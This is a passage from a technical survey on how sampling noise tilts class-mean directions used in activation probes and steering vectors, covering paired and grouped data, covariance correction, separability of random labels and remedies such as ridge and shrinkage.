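Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, observed a similar effect when they varied the number of examples used to compute steering vectors for Llama 3.1 8B. As the sample grew, the raw difference between positive and negative activations shrank, while steering improved. They attribute the shrinkage, which the formula predicts, to regression to the mean. They also found that vectors from small samples worked best at low steering strengths, and that larger samples allowed higher ones. That makes sense if increasing the strength of a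 noisy vector adds mostly noise, but they don't report the vector lengths needed to test this.

The same bias gives researchers a way to check their own data. The estimated length and the scatter within each class are both measurable, and the noise is what the scatter predicts:

1. For each class, add up the sample variances of all $d$ coordinates, dividing by $n-1$ rather than $n$. This gives estimates of $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_+)$ and $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_-)$ without the rest of the covariance matrices.
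2. Divide each total by its class size and add the results to get $\hat\eta^2$.
3. Subtract $\hat\eta^2$ from $\|\hat w\|^2$ to estimate the true squared length $\|\delta\|^2$.
4. Estimate the cosine with the population direction as $\sqrt{1 - \hat\eta^2/\|\hat w\|^2}$.

For the eight toy activations with $\hat w = (3, 0, -1)$, the squared distances from the class mean add up to 6 in each class, so each class has a total variance of $6/3 = 2$ and $\hat\eta^2 = 2/4 + 2/4 = 1$. The squared length of $\hat w$ is 10, so the estimate of the true squared length is $10 - 1 = 9$ and the estimated cosine is $\sqrt{9/10} \approx 0.95$. The approximation is rough with only three dimensions, because much of the noise can lie along $\delta$.

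In the 4,096-dimensional example, step 3 gives 16 on average. With 50 examples per class, its standard error is about 4, small enough to show that the classes differ and that the direction is badly tilted. With ten per class, the standard error is about 19 and the result is often negative. A negative result means that noise alone could explain the whole length of the vector, so we can't tell from the data where $\delta$ points.

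### When a few dimensions hold most of the variance

Real activations vary more in some directions than in others. The formula for $\eta^2$ still holds, because it contains only the total variance, but we should interpret it differently when the variance is concentrated in a few directions.

The dimension $d$ matters only through the total variance. If ten directions have variance 1 and the other 4,086 have variance 0.01, the total is about 51 instead of 4,096, and 50 examples per class give a cosine of 0.94 instead of 0.30. A probe in a 4,096-dimensional space may therefore need few examples or thousands, depending on how the total variance compares with $\|\delta\|^2$.

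Concentration also makes the noise less predictable. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, measures concentration with the participation ratio,

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal component. It equals $d$ when all the variances are equal and 1 when a single direction holds all of the variance. For Gaussian noise, the squared length of the error has a relative standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/\mathrm{PR}}$. That is 2% for a participation ratio of 4,096 and 45% for a ratio of 10.

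The table compares three cases, each with a true length of 4 and 50 examples per class. In the second case, $\delta$ lies outside the ten noisy directions.

| Variance within each class | Total variance | Typical cosine | Range for nine samples in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in all 4,096 directions | 4,096 | 0.30 | 0.28 to 0.32 |
| 409.6 in ten directions, none elsewhere | 4,096 | 0.30 | 0.23 to 0.45 |
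| 1 in ten directions, 0.01 elsewhere | 51 | 0.94 | 0.93 to 0.95 |

Oskin trained models the size of GPT-2 small, with 768 dimensions, and found a participation ratio of roughly ten in the middle layers and seventy or more in the last layer. These figures are for activations on general web text, and the ratio could be quite different within one class of a narrow labelled dataset.

Models of the same width also differ in how many directions account for most of their variance. *DOTResize* (2025) counts the directions needed to cover 99% of the variance in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which both have 4,096 dimensions. Mistral needs far fewer than Llama in many of the early layers.

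If $\delta$ itself lies in the high-variance directions, which seems to be common, we can no longer ignore the noise along $\delta$. In *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces*, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) found the 20 directions along which activations for positive reviews vary most. For reviews from a different domain, those 20 directions contained 94% of the squared length of the difference between positive and negative means in Qwen 2.5 3B, 77% in Llama 3.1 8B and 22% in OLMo 3 7B. Some of that overlap may come from sampling error in the second set of reviews, since that error also falls mostly in high-variance directions.

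Noise along $\delta$ matters little when a property is easy to decode. With 50 examples per class, this noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 within-class standard deviations. If the class means are two within-class standard deviations apart, the noise is about 10% of the true length and mostly changes the estimate's length, not its direction. If the means are only 0.2 standard deviations apart, the noise is as large as the signal, and the estimate points more than 90° away from $\delta$ in about one sample in six.

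### Matched pairs

Matched pairs make the class-mean direction vary less between samples, because the noise that partners share cancels. With $m$ pairs, and $D$ again for the difference within a pair, the expected squared noise is

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\mathrm{Cov}(D))}{m}.$$

If both classes have total variance $T$ and every coordinate has correlation $\rho$ between partners, the expected squared noise with $m$ pairs is $2T(1-\rho)/m$. A correlation of 0.9 therefore removes nine tenths of the squared noise. In the 4,096-dimensional example, 50 pairs with that correlation would give a cosine of 0.70, the same as 500 unpaired examples per class. A correlation of 0.8 would give 0.57.

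The check on one's own data has to use the same formula. Someone who adds up the two class variances separately will count noise that has already cancelled, and will think that the direction is worse than it is. For pairs there is a convenient shortcut. Let $R$ be the root-mean-square length of the individual differences divided by the length of their average. Then

$$\cos(\hat w,\delta) \approx \sqrt{1 - \frac{R^2 - 1}{m-1}}.$$

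$R$ and the estimated cosine are both 1 if all the differences are identical, but if the differences are pure noise, $R^2$ is about $m$ and the estimated cosine is near zero. Heidari and colleagues used 16 pairs of prompts to find their direction separating testing from ordinary use. If the 16 pairs are independent, an estimated cosine of at least 0.9 requires an $R$ of about 2 or less, so a typical single difference can be at most about twice as long as the average of all 16.

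Pairing removes only the variation that the two prompts in a pair share. If changing "real user" to "AI evaluator" moves the activations of different prompts in rather different directions, that variation stays in $D$, however well the pairs match in other respects.

### Examples that share a topic or template

Shared structure can also make a sample less informative. Researchers often write several examples on one topic, or fill a template such as "The city of X is in Y" with many names. Examples from one template tend to deviate from the class mean in the same direction, so the second adds less information than the first.

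Suppose that the data consist of groups of $k$ examples and that a fraction $r$ of the total variance lies between groups. This fraction is the intraclass correlation. The average of one group then has total variance

$$\frac{T}{k}\left[1 + (k-1)r\right],$$

where independent examples would give $T/k$. Survey statisticians call the factor in brackets the design effect. It multiplies $\eta^2$, so $n$ grouped examples are worth only $n/[1+(k-1)r]$ independent ones.

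Said and colleagues had 100 sentiment pairs per language, four on each of 25 topics. If a tenth of the variance in the paired differences lay between topics, the design effect would be 1.3, and the 100 pairs would be equivalent to 77 independent pairs. If half of the variance lay between topics, they would be equivalent to 40. Even in the worst case, where all four pairs on a topic gave the same difference, they would be equivalent to 25.

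Large groups tilt the estimated direction much more. In the earlier unpaired, 4,096-dimensional example, the 500 examples per class could come from ten templates with 50 examples each, with separate templates for the two classes.

| Share of variance between templates | Design effect | Equivalent independent examples per class | Cosine with $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 500 | 0.70 |
| 0.05 | 3.45 | 145 | 0.47 |
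| 0.3 | 15.7 | 32 | 0.24 |

With a share of $r = 0.3$, filling the same ten templates with more names barely helps. The number of equivalent examples cannot exceed $10/0.3 = 33$, so the cosine stays below 0.25. Writing new templates helps more. Using the same templates in both classes also helps, because whatever a template adds to both averages cancels in the subtraction. The relevant $r$ is then the share for the differences between the classes, which may be much smaller.

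The check can account for groups by averaging the differences within each topic and treating the topic averages as the sample. Said and colleagues' data would then give 25 average differences rather than 100 individual ones, and $\hat\eta^2$ would be the total variance of those 25 vectors divided by 25. Treating all 100 pairs as independent would make the direction look more certain than it is.

### A fixed concept set and changing random examples

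In image research, the two classes often have very different sizes. Concept examples, such as pictures of stripes, take work to collect, while the comparison class consists of random images from a large pool. Wenkmann and Garreau note that a typical concept in a widely used collection has about 50 examples. Their ICML 2026 paper studies how much a concept vector changes when a researcher keeps the same concept set and draws a new set of $N$ random examples.

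For the difference of means the proof takes a few lines. The concept examples stay the same in every run, so their mean $\bar x$ is a constant and has no variance. All the variation in $\bar x - \bar z$ comes from the mean of the random examples, $\bar z$. This is a sum of $N$ independent terms, each with weight $1/N$, so each contributes $\Sigma_z/N^2$ to the covariance, where $\Sigma_z$ is the covariance of a single random example. Adding $N$ of them gives

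$$\mathrm{tr}(\mathrm{Cov}(\bar x - \bar z)) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_z)}{N}.$$

The result is exact for every $N$ and equals the formula for $\eta^2$ without one of its two terms. For penalised logistic regression, Wenkmann and Garreau prove a $1/N$ decline only for large $N$ and under further assumptions, including that the random examples surround the concept mean and that the fitted weights converge.

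Their experiments cover images, text, a table of census records and models that combine images with text. For each value of $N$ tested, from 10 to 300, they computed 50 vectors, added up the variances of the coordinates, and repeated the procedure ten times. They then fitted curves of the form $a/N + b$, where $b$ is the variance that would remain however many random examples were added. The difference of means followed the $1/N$ law most closely. In two layers of a BERT text classifier, its fitted $b$ was below one millionth, compared with about 0.1 for logistic regression and 0.2 to 0.3 for the support vector machine. These totals depend on the length of a vector as well as its angle, so they show how each method's variance falls but can't be used to rank the methods by how far their directions tilt.

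Researchers who use concept vectors often want a score rather than a direction. The TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) score for a class such as "zebra" is the fraction of zebra images for which a small step along the concept direction would raise the model's output for that class. The direction settles down as the sample grows, but in many of the experiments the variance of the score fell at first and then levelled off.

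Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this to borderline images. The effect of the step on one image is a dot product with the concept vector, so its sampling variance falls as $1/N$. But the score depends only on the sign of each effect. A small error won't change the sign if the limiting effect is clearly positive, but if the limiting effect is exactly zero, the sign is equally likely to be positive or negative however small the error becomes. The errors for different borderline images are also correlated, so many of their signs can flip together.

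Exact zeros should be rare in a network with continuous activations. An image whose effect is close to zero will eventually get a stable sign, perhaps at an $N$ far above 300, so an apparent plateau up to 300 may be a slow decline. The fitted floors for the difference of means also vary widely. For the input layer of the census model, the floor corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.14 in the score, which could turn a 0.7 into a 0.56. It is about 0.02 for one layer of the image network ResNet-50 and practically zero for one BERT layer.

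Wenkmann and Garreau recommend using the difference of means with as many random examples as possible to get a stable direction. To get a stable score, they recommend splitting the random examples into several sets, computing a score with each and averaging the scores, because the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of sets. But each score then comes from a smaller sample, which tilts the direction more, so even the average of many scores can differ from the score that the population direction would give.

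The $1/N$ law also leaves out error from the concept set. Every run uses the same 50 concept images, so their contribution to the error, $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_+)/50$, doesn't add to the variance between runs, but it still tilts the direction. The next table uses the 4,096-dimensional example with 50 fixed positives and increasing numbers of random negatives.

| Random examples $N$ | Cosine between two runs with the same concept set | Cosine with the population direction |
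|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| 500 | 0.92 | 0.39 |
| 5,000 | 0.99 | 0.40 |

At 5,000 random examples, the runs give almost exactly the same direction, but it is 66 degrees from the right one. A researcher who repeated only the random draw would conclude that the vector was stable. The remaining error shows up only if the researcher also draws new concept examples. Wenkmann and Garreau do this in an appendix, where they vary the size of the concept set. They find that larger sets generally give more stable vectors in all four kinds of data, but they don't prove a rate for this case.

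### A convergence test on 36 datasets

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, directly tested how many pairs of examples it takes to estimate a class-mean direction in a language model. The study used 36 datasets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, each with one answer that matches a target behaviour and one that doesn't. Braun appended each answer in turn to the question and recorded the activation of Llama 2-7B-Chat at layer 13, at the position of the answer. The two members of a pair therefore differ only in the answer.

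Braun used the average of 500 paired differences as the reference direction, then computed directions from random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs, with 25 subsets of each size. For most datasets, the average cosine similarity to the reference was above 0.9 at 100 pairs and above 0.95 at 150. Braun concluded that about 150 pairs are enough for a stable direction on most of the datasets.

The subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the reference, which raises the agreement. At 500 pairs the cosine would be exactly 1, whatever the data. We can work out the size of this effect for smaller subsets. Write $a = \mathrm{tr}(\mathrm{Cov}(D))/\|\delta\|^2$, which plays the same role for pairs as $n_0$ does for unpaired examples. A subset of $m$ pairs shares part of its error with the reference, and the expected cosine between them is about

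$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + a/500}{1 + a/m}}.$$

The cosine with the population direction is only $1/\sqrt{1+a/m}$. Setting the first expression equal to the reported thresholds and solving for $a$ gives the corrected values.

| Pairs in subset | Cosine with the overlapping reference | Implied cosine with the population direction | Implied cosine with 500 new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
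| 150 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.91 |

The correction is modest for datasets at these thresholds and smaller for those above them. It matters most for datasets that converge slowly. If the two kinds of answer had no average difference, the direction from a subset of 100 pairs would still have a cosine of about 0.45 with the reference, and the direction from 150 pairs would have a cosine of about 0.55.

Braun's conclusion holds in a slightly weaker form for most of these datasets. The thresholds correspond to values of $a$ between about 24 and 31, compared with $n_0 = 512$ in the worked example, although Llama 2-7B-Chat also has 4,096 dimensions. Estimating a direction from these data therefore takes roughly a twentieth as many pairs as the worked example needs examples per class. Close matching within pairs and concentrated variance could both contribute to the difference. The figure of 150 may not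 hold for unpaired texts, or for pairs that differ in more than one answer.

*Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) uses the same model and datasets. It reports that vectors computed from 5 to 30 samples vary too widely to show the differences between ways of writing the prompts, while vectors from 200 to 500 samples have a cosine similarity above 0.99 with each other. Each dataset has 1,000 samples, so two random draws of 500 from a whole dataset would share about 250, and this overlap would raise the similarity here too.

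Convergence speed varied considerably between datasets, and Braun found that the directions that converged fastest also tended to steer best. Braun separately found that steering works better when the individual differences point in similar directions. These findings are closely connected, because a single difference has a typical cosine of about $1/\sqrt{1+a}$ with the population direction, and the same $a$ determines how quickly the average converges. The average therefore converges faster on datasets with more consistent differences.

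## How a tilted direction loses accuracy, and when covariance correction fails

In the 4,096-dimensional case, the direction estimated from 50 examples per class was 73 degrees from the population direction. A probe using this estimate still classifies about 72% of new activations correctly, compared with 97.7% for the population direction. Accuracy falls much less than the cosine because errors in the direction add random variation to the scores but leave the average gap between the classes almost unchanged.

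### From the cosine to the accuracy

The accuracy formula from the two-dimensional example applies to Gaussian classes with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$ and a threshold at the midpoint. The accuracy is $\Phi(z)$, with

$$z = \frac{w\cdot\delta}{2\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}}.$$

The formula holds because a weighted sum of Gaussian coordinates is also Gaussian, so the scores in each class follow a normal distribution. The probe misclassifies an example when its score is more than $z$ standard deviations from its class average in the direction of the other class.

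If every coordinate has variance 1 and no two are correlated, the square root is the length of $w$, and $z$ becomes $\tfrac12\|\delta\|\cos(w,\delta)$. Inserting the approximate cosine from the last section gives

$$z \approx \frac{\|\delta\|}{2\sqrt{1+n_0/n}}.$$

| Examples per class | Cosine with $\delta$ | $z$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 72% |
| 500 | 0.70 | 1.41 | 92% |
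| 5,000 | 0.95 | 1.90 | 97% |
| Unlimited | 1 | 2 | 97.7% |

The AUROC is $\Phi(\sqrt2\,z)$, or 0.80 with 50 examples per class, because the difference between a random positive score and a random negative score has twice the variance of a single score. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, tested this relation on logistic probes for Llama and Qwen models. The scores within each class were close to normal, and the measured AUROCs mostly fell on the predicted curve without any fitted parameters. The Gaussian assumption therefore seems reasonable for scores, even if the activations are not Gaussian.

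### Why a mostly wrong direction can still classify

Write the estimated direction as $\hat w = \delta + e$ and let $m$ be the true midpoint. The score of a new activation, measured from the midpoint, is

$$\hat w\cdot(x-m) = \delta\cdot(x-m) + e\cdot(x-m).$$

For a positive activation in the example, the term with $\delta$ averages 8 and has a standard deviation of 4. The term with $e$ averages about zero, because the noise is nearly at right angles to $\delta$, and has a standard deviation of 12.8. The gap between the class mean scores is therefore still about 16, but the standard deviation of the scores rises from 4 to 13.4. Although noise makes up 91% of the squared length of $\hat w$, accuracy is still 72%.

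An accuracy of 90% requires a cosine of only 0.64, an angle of 50 degrees, which takes about 360 examples per class. Raising the cosine to 0.9 takes about 2,200. Fan and Lv (2009), in *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space*, distinguish the aim of accurate parameters from that of accurate predictions, and note that results about one are not enough for the other.

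The cosine determines the accuracy only if the activations scatter equally in all directions. In general, the noise adds $e^\top\Sigma e$ to the variance of the scores. Its expected value is $2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)/n$, so

$$z \approx \frac{\|\delta\|^2}{2\sqrt{\delta^\top\Sigma\delta + 2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)/n}}.$$

The tilt depends on the sum of the variances along the principal components, while the loss of accuracy depends on the sum of their squares. Accuracy therefore falls more than the cosine suggests when the variance is concentrated in a few directions. One case in the last section had all of its within-class variance in ten directions and none along $\delta$. Its typical cosine at 50 examples per class was also 0.30, but its accuracy is only about 51%, because the estimation noise lies in the same directions in which new activations vary most. The population direction would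 make no errors in this case, so correcting for the covariance could improve accuracy a lot.

### Unequal classes move the threshold

So far the threshold has been the true midpoint, but a real probe uses the midpoint of the two estimated means. This lowers accuracy by only about a tenth of a percentage point with 50 examples in each class, but it ruins the classifier with 50 positives and 5,000 negatives.

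Nearly all of the noise is then in the positive mean. On average, a new positive activation is closer to the true positive mean than to the true negative mean by 16 in squared distance, but noise in the estimated positive mean adds about 82 to the squared distance to that mean. The probe therefore classifies nearly every new activation as negative, and its balanced accuracy is 50%. Its AUROC is 0.87, higher than the 0.80 from two classes of 50, because the direction has improved.

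Hall and Pham (2010), in *Optimal Properties of Centroid-Based Classifiers for Very High-Dimensional Data*, give a simple correction. Using the notation of the last section, it lowers the threshold by

$$\frac12\left(\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\hat\Sigma_+)}{n_+}-\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\hat\Sigma_-)}{n_-}\right).$$

In the example this is about 41, which raises balanced accuracy to 79%. The correction also helps when the classes are equally large but one is more variable. It needs at least two examples per class to estimate the variances.

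Extra negatives therefore help as long as the threshold is right. Even an unlimited number can only remove the negative class's half of the squared noise, which helps as much as doubling both classes. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, compared balanced training sets with sets that had 1,750 negatives for detecting spam and 340 for detecting dishonest answers. With 1 to 10 positives, the extra negatives raised the average AUROC of the five best types of probe by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for honesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains were 0.000 and 0.007. These results support the calculation only indirectly, because the best probes included types other than class-mean probes. They also would not reveal a badly placed threshold, because AUROC doesn't depend on one.

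### Inverting a covariance matrix from too few examples

The covariance-corrected probe multiplies the class-mean direction by $\Sigma^{-1}$, so it needs an estimate of $\Sigma$. The usual estimate, $\hat\Sigma$, comes from the examples' deviations from their class means. These deviations sum to zero within each class, so with $n$ examples per class, at most $2n-2$ of them are linearly independent. With 50 examples per class, they span 98 of the 4,096 dimensions. The estimated variance is zero in the other 3,998, so $\hat\Sigma$ is singular and has no inverse.

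One workaround is the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse, which inverts the non-zero eigenvalues and discards the directions whose eigenvalue is zero. This confines the probe to 98 directions, which in the example contain, on average, 2.4% of the squared length of $\delta$.

Another option is to add a tiny multiple of the identity matrix, called a ridge, before inverting. Inverting then divides by a tiny number in the directions with zero estimated variance, so almost all of the probe's weight falls on the 3,998 dimensions that the pseudo-inverse discards.

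Neither method works well when the number of examples is close to the number of dimensions. Random variation spreads out the sample eigenvalues even if the true ones are all equal, and the smallest non-zero ones fall close to zero. If the true variance along some direction is 1 and the estimate is 0.01, the inverse multiplies that part of $\hat w$, noise included, by 100. New activations vary along this direction as much as along any other, so their scores become very noisy.

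For the example, standard results on large random matrices give the following accuracies.

| Examples per class | Class-mean direction | Corrected, pseudo-inverse | Corrected, tiny ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 72% | 54% | 72% |
| 500 | 92% | 73% | 89% |
| 2,000 | 96% | 61% | 61% |
| 5,000 | 97% | 93% | 93% |

The true covariance matrix here is the identity, so there is nothing to correct, and any accuracy the correction loses is due to error in estimating the matrix. Both corrected probes get worse between 500 and 2,000 examples per class, because 2,000 per class gives 4,000 examples in total, very close to the 4,096 dimensions. Even with 5,000 examples per class, the correction lowers accuracy by four points.

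Qu (2026), in *Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling*, found a more extreme failure in a family of seven kernel methods related to Fisher's discriminant. With the same number of examples in every class, the pseudo-inverse used in three of the methods removed all information about differences between classes. Rounding errors then affected the results so much that using a different number of processor threads changed one method's accuracy by up to 57 percentage points. A properly chosen ridge fixed the problem, and the resulting method beat the best of the original seven in 45 of 48 settings.

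### Ignoring the correlations

Statisticians met this problem earlier with gene-expression data, which often have thousands of measurements for each of a few dozen patients. One response is to estimate each coordinate's variance but treat all correlations as zero. The resulting classifier, called the independence rule or naive Bayes, gives coordinate $j$ the weight $\hat\delta_j/\hat\sigma_j^2$.

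Bickel and Levina (2004), in *Some theory for Fisher’s linear discriminant function, ‘naive Bayes’, and some alternatives*, compared this rule with Fisher's for two Gaussian classes that share a covariance matrix. They considered the worst case over all problems that meet these conditions:

- The best possible $z$ is at least $c/2$, for a fixed $c$.
- The eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ stay between two positive constants.
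- The class means belong to a restricted set in which later coordinates become small, so that an estimator which shrinks them towards zero has a vanishing total error.

If $d/n$ grows without limit, the worst-case accuracy of Fisher's rule with a pseudo-inverse falls to 50%. If $\log d/n$ goes to zero, the worst-case accuracy of the independence rule approaches

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{K_0}}{1+K_0}\,c\right),$$

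where $K_0$ is the largest allowed ratio between the biggest and smallest eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. With $K_0 = 1$ there are no correlations and the rule is as good as the best possible one. Bickel and Levina estimate a ratio of about 30 for a set of leukaemia data. With $c=4$, this would guarantee 76% where the best rule gets 97.7%, although typical problems should be easier than the worst case.

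The two-dimensional example is one of these worst cases. Its correlation of 0.8 gives eigenvalues of 1.8 and 0.2, so $K_0 = 9$. With $c = 3.33$, the formula gives 84%, which is exactly the accuracy of the class-mean direction in that example.

The guarantee no longer holds if a few directions dominate the scatter. In Bickel and Levina's example, every pair of coordinates has the same correlation $\rho$. The largest eigenvalue is $1+(d-1)\rho$, which grows with $d$, and the worst-case accuracy of the independence rule also falls to 50%. This is a concern for language models because Oskin found that a few directions held most of the variance in the middle layers of small models.

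Results about the independence rule don't automatically apply to class-mean probes either, because a class-mean probe doesn't divide by the variances. Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have variances of 100 and 1, and the class means differ by 2 on each. The class-mean direction weights both equally and reaches 58% accuracy. The independence rule gives the noisy coordinate a hundredth of the weight and reaches 84%. The two rules coincide only if all the variances are equal, as in the 4,096-dimensional example. Rescaling requires estimating only $d$ variances, instead of the millions of covariances in a full correction.

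Other statisticians have objected that correlations can be too useful to discard. In *A ROAD to Classification in High Dimensional Space*, Fan, Feng and Tong (2010) consider a correlation matrix in which half the eigenvalues are ten times as large as the other half, with the mean difference spread equally over all the eigenvectors. If the independence rule has an error rate of 31%, Fisher's rule would have one of about 19% if the covariance matrix were known, which in practice it is not. (The paper gives 6.7% because it multiplies $z$ by 3 instead of $\sqrt3$.)

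### Noise in the means is enough to ruin a probe

Bickel and Levina's conditions allow the class means to be estimated well. Fan and Fan (2008), in *High-Dimensional Classification Using Features Annealed Independence Rules*, drop that assumption and use ordinary sample averages. They assume Gaussian classes of comparable size with the same covariance matrix, a bounded largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, and far fewer examples than $d$ but far more than $\log d$.

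In the simplest case, with unit variances, no correlations and equal classes, their expression reduces to

$$z \approx \frac{\|\delta\|^2}{2\sqrt{\|\delta\|^2 + 2d/n}},$$

which is the formula behind the accuracies at the start of this section. If $\|\delta\|^2$ is small compared with $\sqrt{d/n}$, then $z$ is close to zero and the rule does no better than guessing. This can happen even if the population direction would separate the classes almost perfectly.

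With $\|\delta\|$ fixed at 4 and 50 examples per class, adding coordinates that don't differ between the classes lowers accuracy. It is 96% with 100 coordinates, 72% with 4,096, 55% with 100,000 and 52% with a million, while the best possible accuracy stays at 97.7%. Accuracy falls because each added coordinate gets a small random weight, and the errors from these weights add up.

Fan and Fan also prove that, under mild conditions, almost all randomly chosen directions are close to useless. In the 4,096-dimensional example, a typical random direction has 51% accuracy. A class-mean direction with a cosine of 0.30 is therefore much better than a random one, although both are far from the right direction.

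Hall and Pham show that often no method can avoid this collapse. They assume that the correlations between coordinates are weak and that the dimension is at least comparable to the number of examples. The class-mean classifier, with the threshold correction, then becomes reliable once $\|\delta\|^2$ is a large enough multiple of $\sqrt{d/n}$, which is the same boundary as Fan and Fan's. They also prove that below a small enough multiple, no classifier can be reliable if the difference between the classes is irregular, like random noise, and spread over enough coordinates. In the example $\|\delta\|^2$ is 16 and $\sqrt{d/n}$ is 9, so 50 examples per class is near the fewest that any method could work with.

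The class-mean classifier is therefore hard to beat when correlations are weak and the signal is spread out. If either condition fails, other methods can do better.

### Perfect separation of random labels

The same shortage of examples causes a different problem for an unpenalised logistic probe. With more dimensions than examples, some linear rule nearly always separates the training examples perfectly. Whenever such a rule exists, scaling up its weights always lowers the loss, so no finite weights minimise it.

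Cover's theorem states how often this happens for random labels. Suppose that $N$ points are in general position, which means that no hyperplane contains more than $d$ of them, and label each by a coin toss. Mehlig (2019), in *Artifical Neural Networks*, gives the formula for boundaries through the origin. Allowing a threshold is equivalent to adding one dimension, so the probability that a linear rule can separate the two classes is

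$$P = \left(\frac12\right)^{N-1}\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

for $N > d+1$, and 1 for smaller $N$. It equals one half at $N = 2(d+1)$. For eight points in three dimensions, the size of the toy data set, exactly half of all labellings are separable.

In high dimensions the probability drops sharply around this point. With $d = 4{,}096$, a linear rule can separate any labelling of up to 4,097 points. The probability that it can separate randomly labelled points is still about 98% at 8,000 points, 50% at 8,194 and about 1% at 8,400. A logistic probe with 100% training accuracy on a few hundred examples would also have reached 100% with random labels.

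Class-mean probes have this problem too, although they don't fit anything by minimising a loss. Suppose the two classes have identical distributions and we average 50 examples of each. Each training example is included in its own class average, so it pulls the direction towards itself. The training scores then lie about 6.4 standard deviations on the correct side of the threshold, so training accuracy is practically 100%, while accuracy on new examples is 50%.

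A direction that separates the training data perfectly can still be a good probe. Hall and Pham report that the support vector machine, which also separates such data perfectly, has the same optimality property as the class-mean classifier under somewhat stricter conditions. Training accuracy can't distinguish a good probe from a worthless one on such data.

### Remedies and their assumptions

Most remedies keep part of the covariance correction and suppress the parts that the data can't support. With a ridge of adjustable size, the direction is

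$$\hat w_\mu = (\hat\Sigma + \mu I)^{-1}(\hat\mu_+ - \hat\mu_-).$$

A very large ridge $\mu$ gives the class-mean direction, up to scale. A smaller $\mu$ corrects for directions with large estimated variance but treats directions with estimated variance well below $\mu$ almost alike. This suits data in which a few directions account for most of the variance. In the example with ten noisy directions, where the plain class-mean probe got 51%, the 100 examples are enough to identify all ten. Even a tiny ridge then removes them from the probe and recovers $\delta$. The penalty in logistic regression has a similar effect.

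Covariance shrinkage replaces $\hat\Sigma$ with a weighted average of itself and a multiple of the identity matrix. It gives the same set of directions as the ridge. The Ledoit–Wolf method calculates the weight from the data, so tuning needs no held-out examples. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) applies it to language-model activations in a probe that tells human text from generated text. The Ledoit–Wolf weight is meant to make the covariance estimate accurate, but the most accurate estimate may not give the best classifier.

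In Qu's experiments on text embeddings, with 2 to 10 examples per class, whether shrinkage helped depended on the embedding model. On embeddings from E5-Mistral, which is based on a language model, the shrunk covariance correction beat both the nearest-mean classifier and a tuned logistic probe in all 16 settings, by an average of 7.1 and 3.1 points respectively. On embeddings from BGE-large, it did worse than the nearest-mean classifier in all 16.

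E5-Mistral gained more from the correction than BGE-large, even when its 4,096 dimensions were reduced to BGE-large's 1,024. The shape of the scatter is a more likely explanation than the number of dimensions, though Qu did not measure it directly. These tasks had between 4 and 150 classes, all of which contributed to a single covariance estimate. With five examples per class, 77 classes provide 308 independent deviations for that estimate, while the two classes of a yes-or-no probe would provide only eight.

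Choosing the strength of a ridge or penalty also takes data. Qu found that logistic probes with the default penalty scored 3 to 4 points lower than those with a penalty tuned by cross-validation within the training examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim used fixed settings in their main results because someone with only a few positive examples can't spare any for validation.

Even the variances can be hard to estimate from very few examples. Hall and Pham tested five classifiers on 117 measurements of suspicious regions in breast X-rays. With three examples per class, the independence rule averaged about 50% accuracy. Adding the best ridge, chosen in hindsight, to its variances raised this to 68%. With 20 examples per class, the gain was only 2 points. Hall and Pham note that choosing a ridge from so few examples can make the classifier worse. The class-mean classifier, which uses variances only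 to set its threshold, was almost always the most accurate of the five with five or more examples per class.

Another approach is to keep only the leading principal components of the activations and correct the covariance within them. With 20 components, the covariance has only 210 distinct entries to estimate, and with 50 examples per class, errors in those estimates lower $z$ by only about a tenth. This approach assumes that the classes differ mainly along high-variance directions. The results of Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues suggest that this is true of some models but not others. The components can be computed from unlabelled text, leaving the labelled examples for estimating the means and the correction.

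Fan and Fan instead keep only the coordinates on which the classes differ clearly, as measured by a two-sample $t$-statistic. This works well if the difference is concentrated in a few coordinates. Suppose the whole difference of length 4 in our example lay in 16 coordinates, with a difference of 1 in each. At 50 examples per class, each would have a $t$-statistic of about 5. A cut-off of 4 would keep most of the 16 and, on average, less than one of the others, and accuracy would rise from 72% to about 96%. If the same difference were spread evenly over all the coordinates, the typical $t$-statistic would be about 0.3 and the selection would be close to random. Fan and colleagues also assume that a few coordinates suffice, but they choose the weights jointly to take correlations into account. The linear representation hypothesis gives no reason to expect such sparsity, because a concept's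 direction can involve every coordinate.

Shuffling each coordinate's values separately across the examples in each class preserves the class means and each coordinate's variance but breaks the correlations between coordinates. To measure how much those correlations matter, one can fit one logistic probe to the shuffled data and another to the original data, then compare them on new, unshuffled activations. In the two-dimensional example with plenty of data, the probe fitted to shuffled data would match the class-mean direction, and the probe fitted to the original data would match the corrected direction.

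The shuffled probe approximates the independence rule, so it matches the class-mean direction only if the coordinates have similar variances. The comparison also requires many examples. With 50 per class, two shuffled coordinates typically still have a chance correlation of about 0.14 within a class, and a logistic probe can fit thousands of these correlations just as it fits random labels.

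## How the estimators compare on language-model activations

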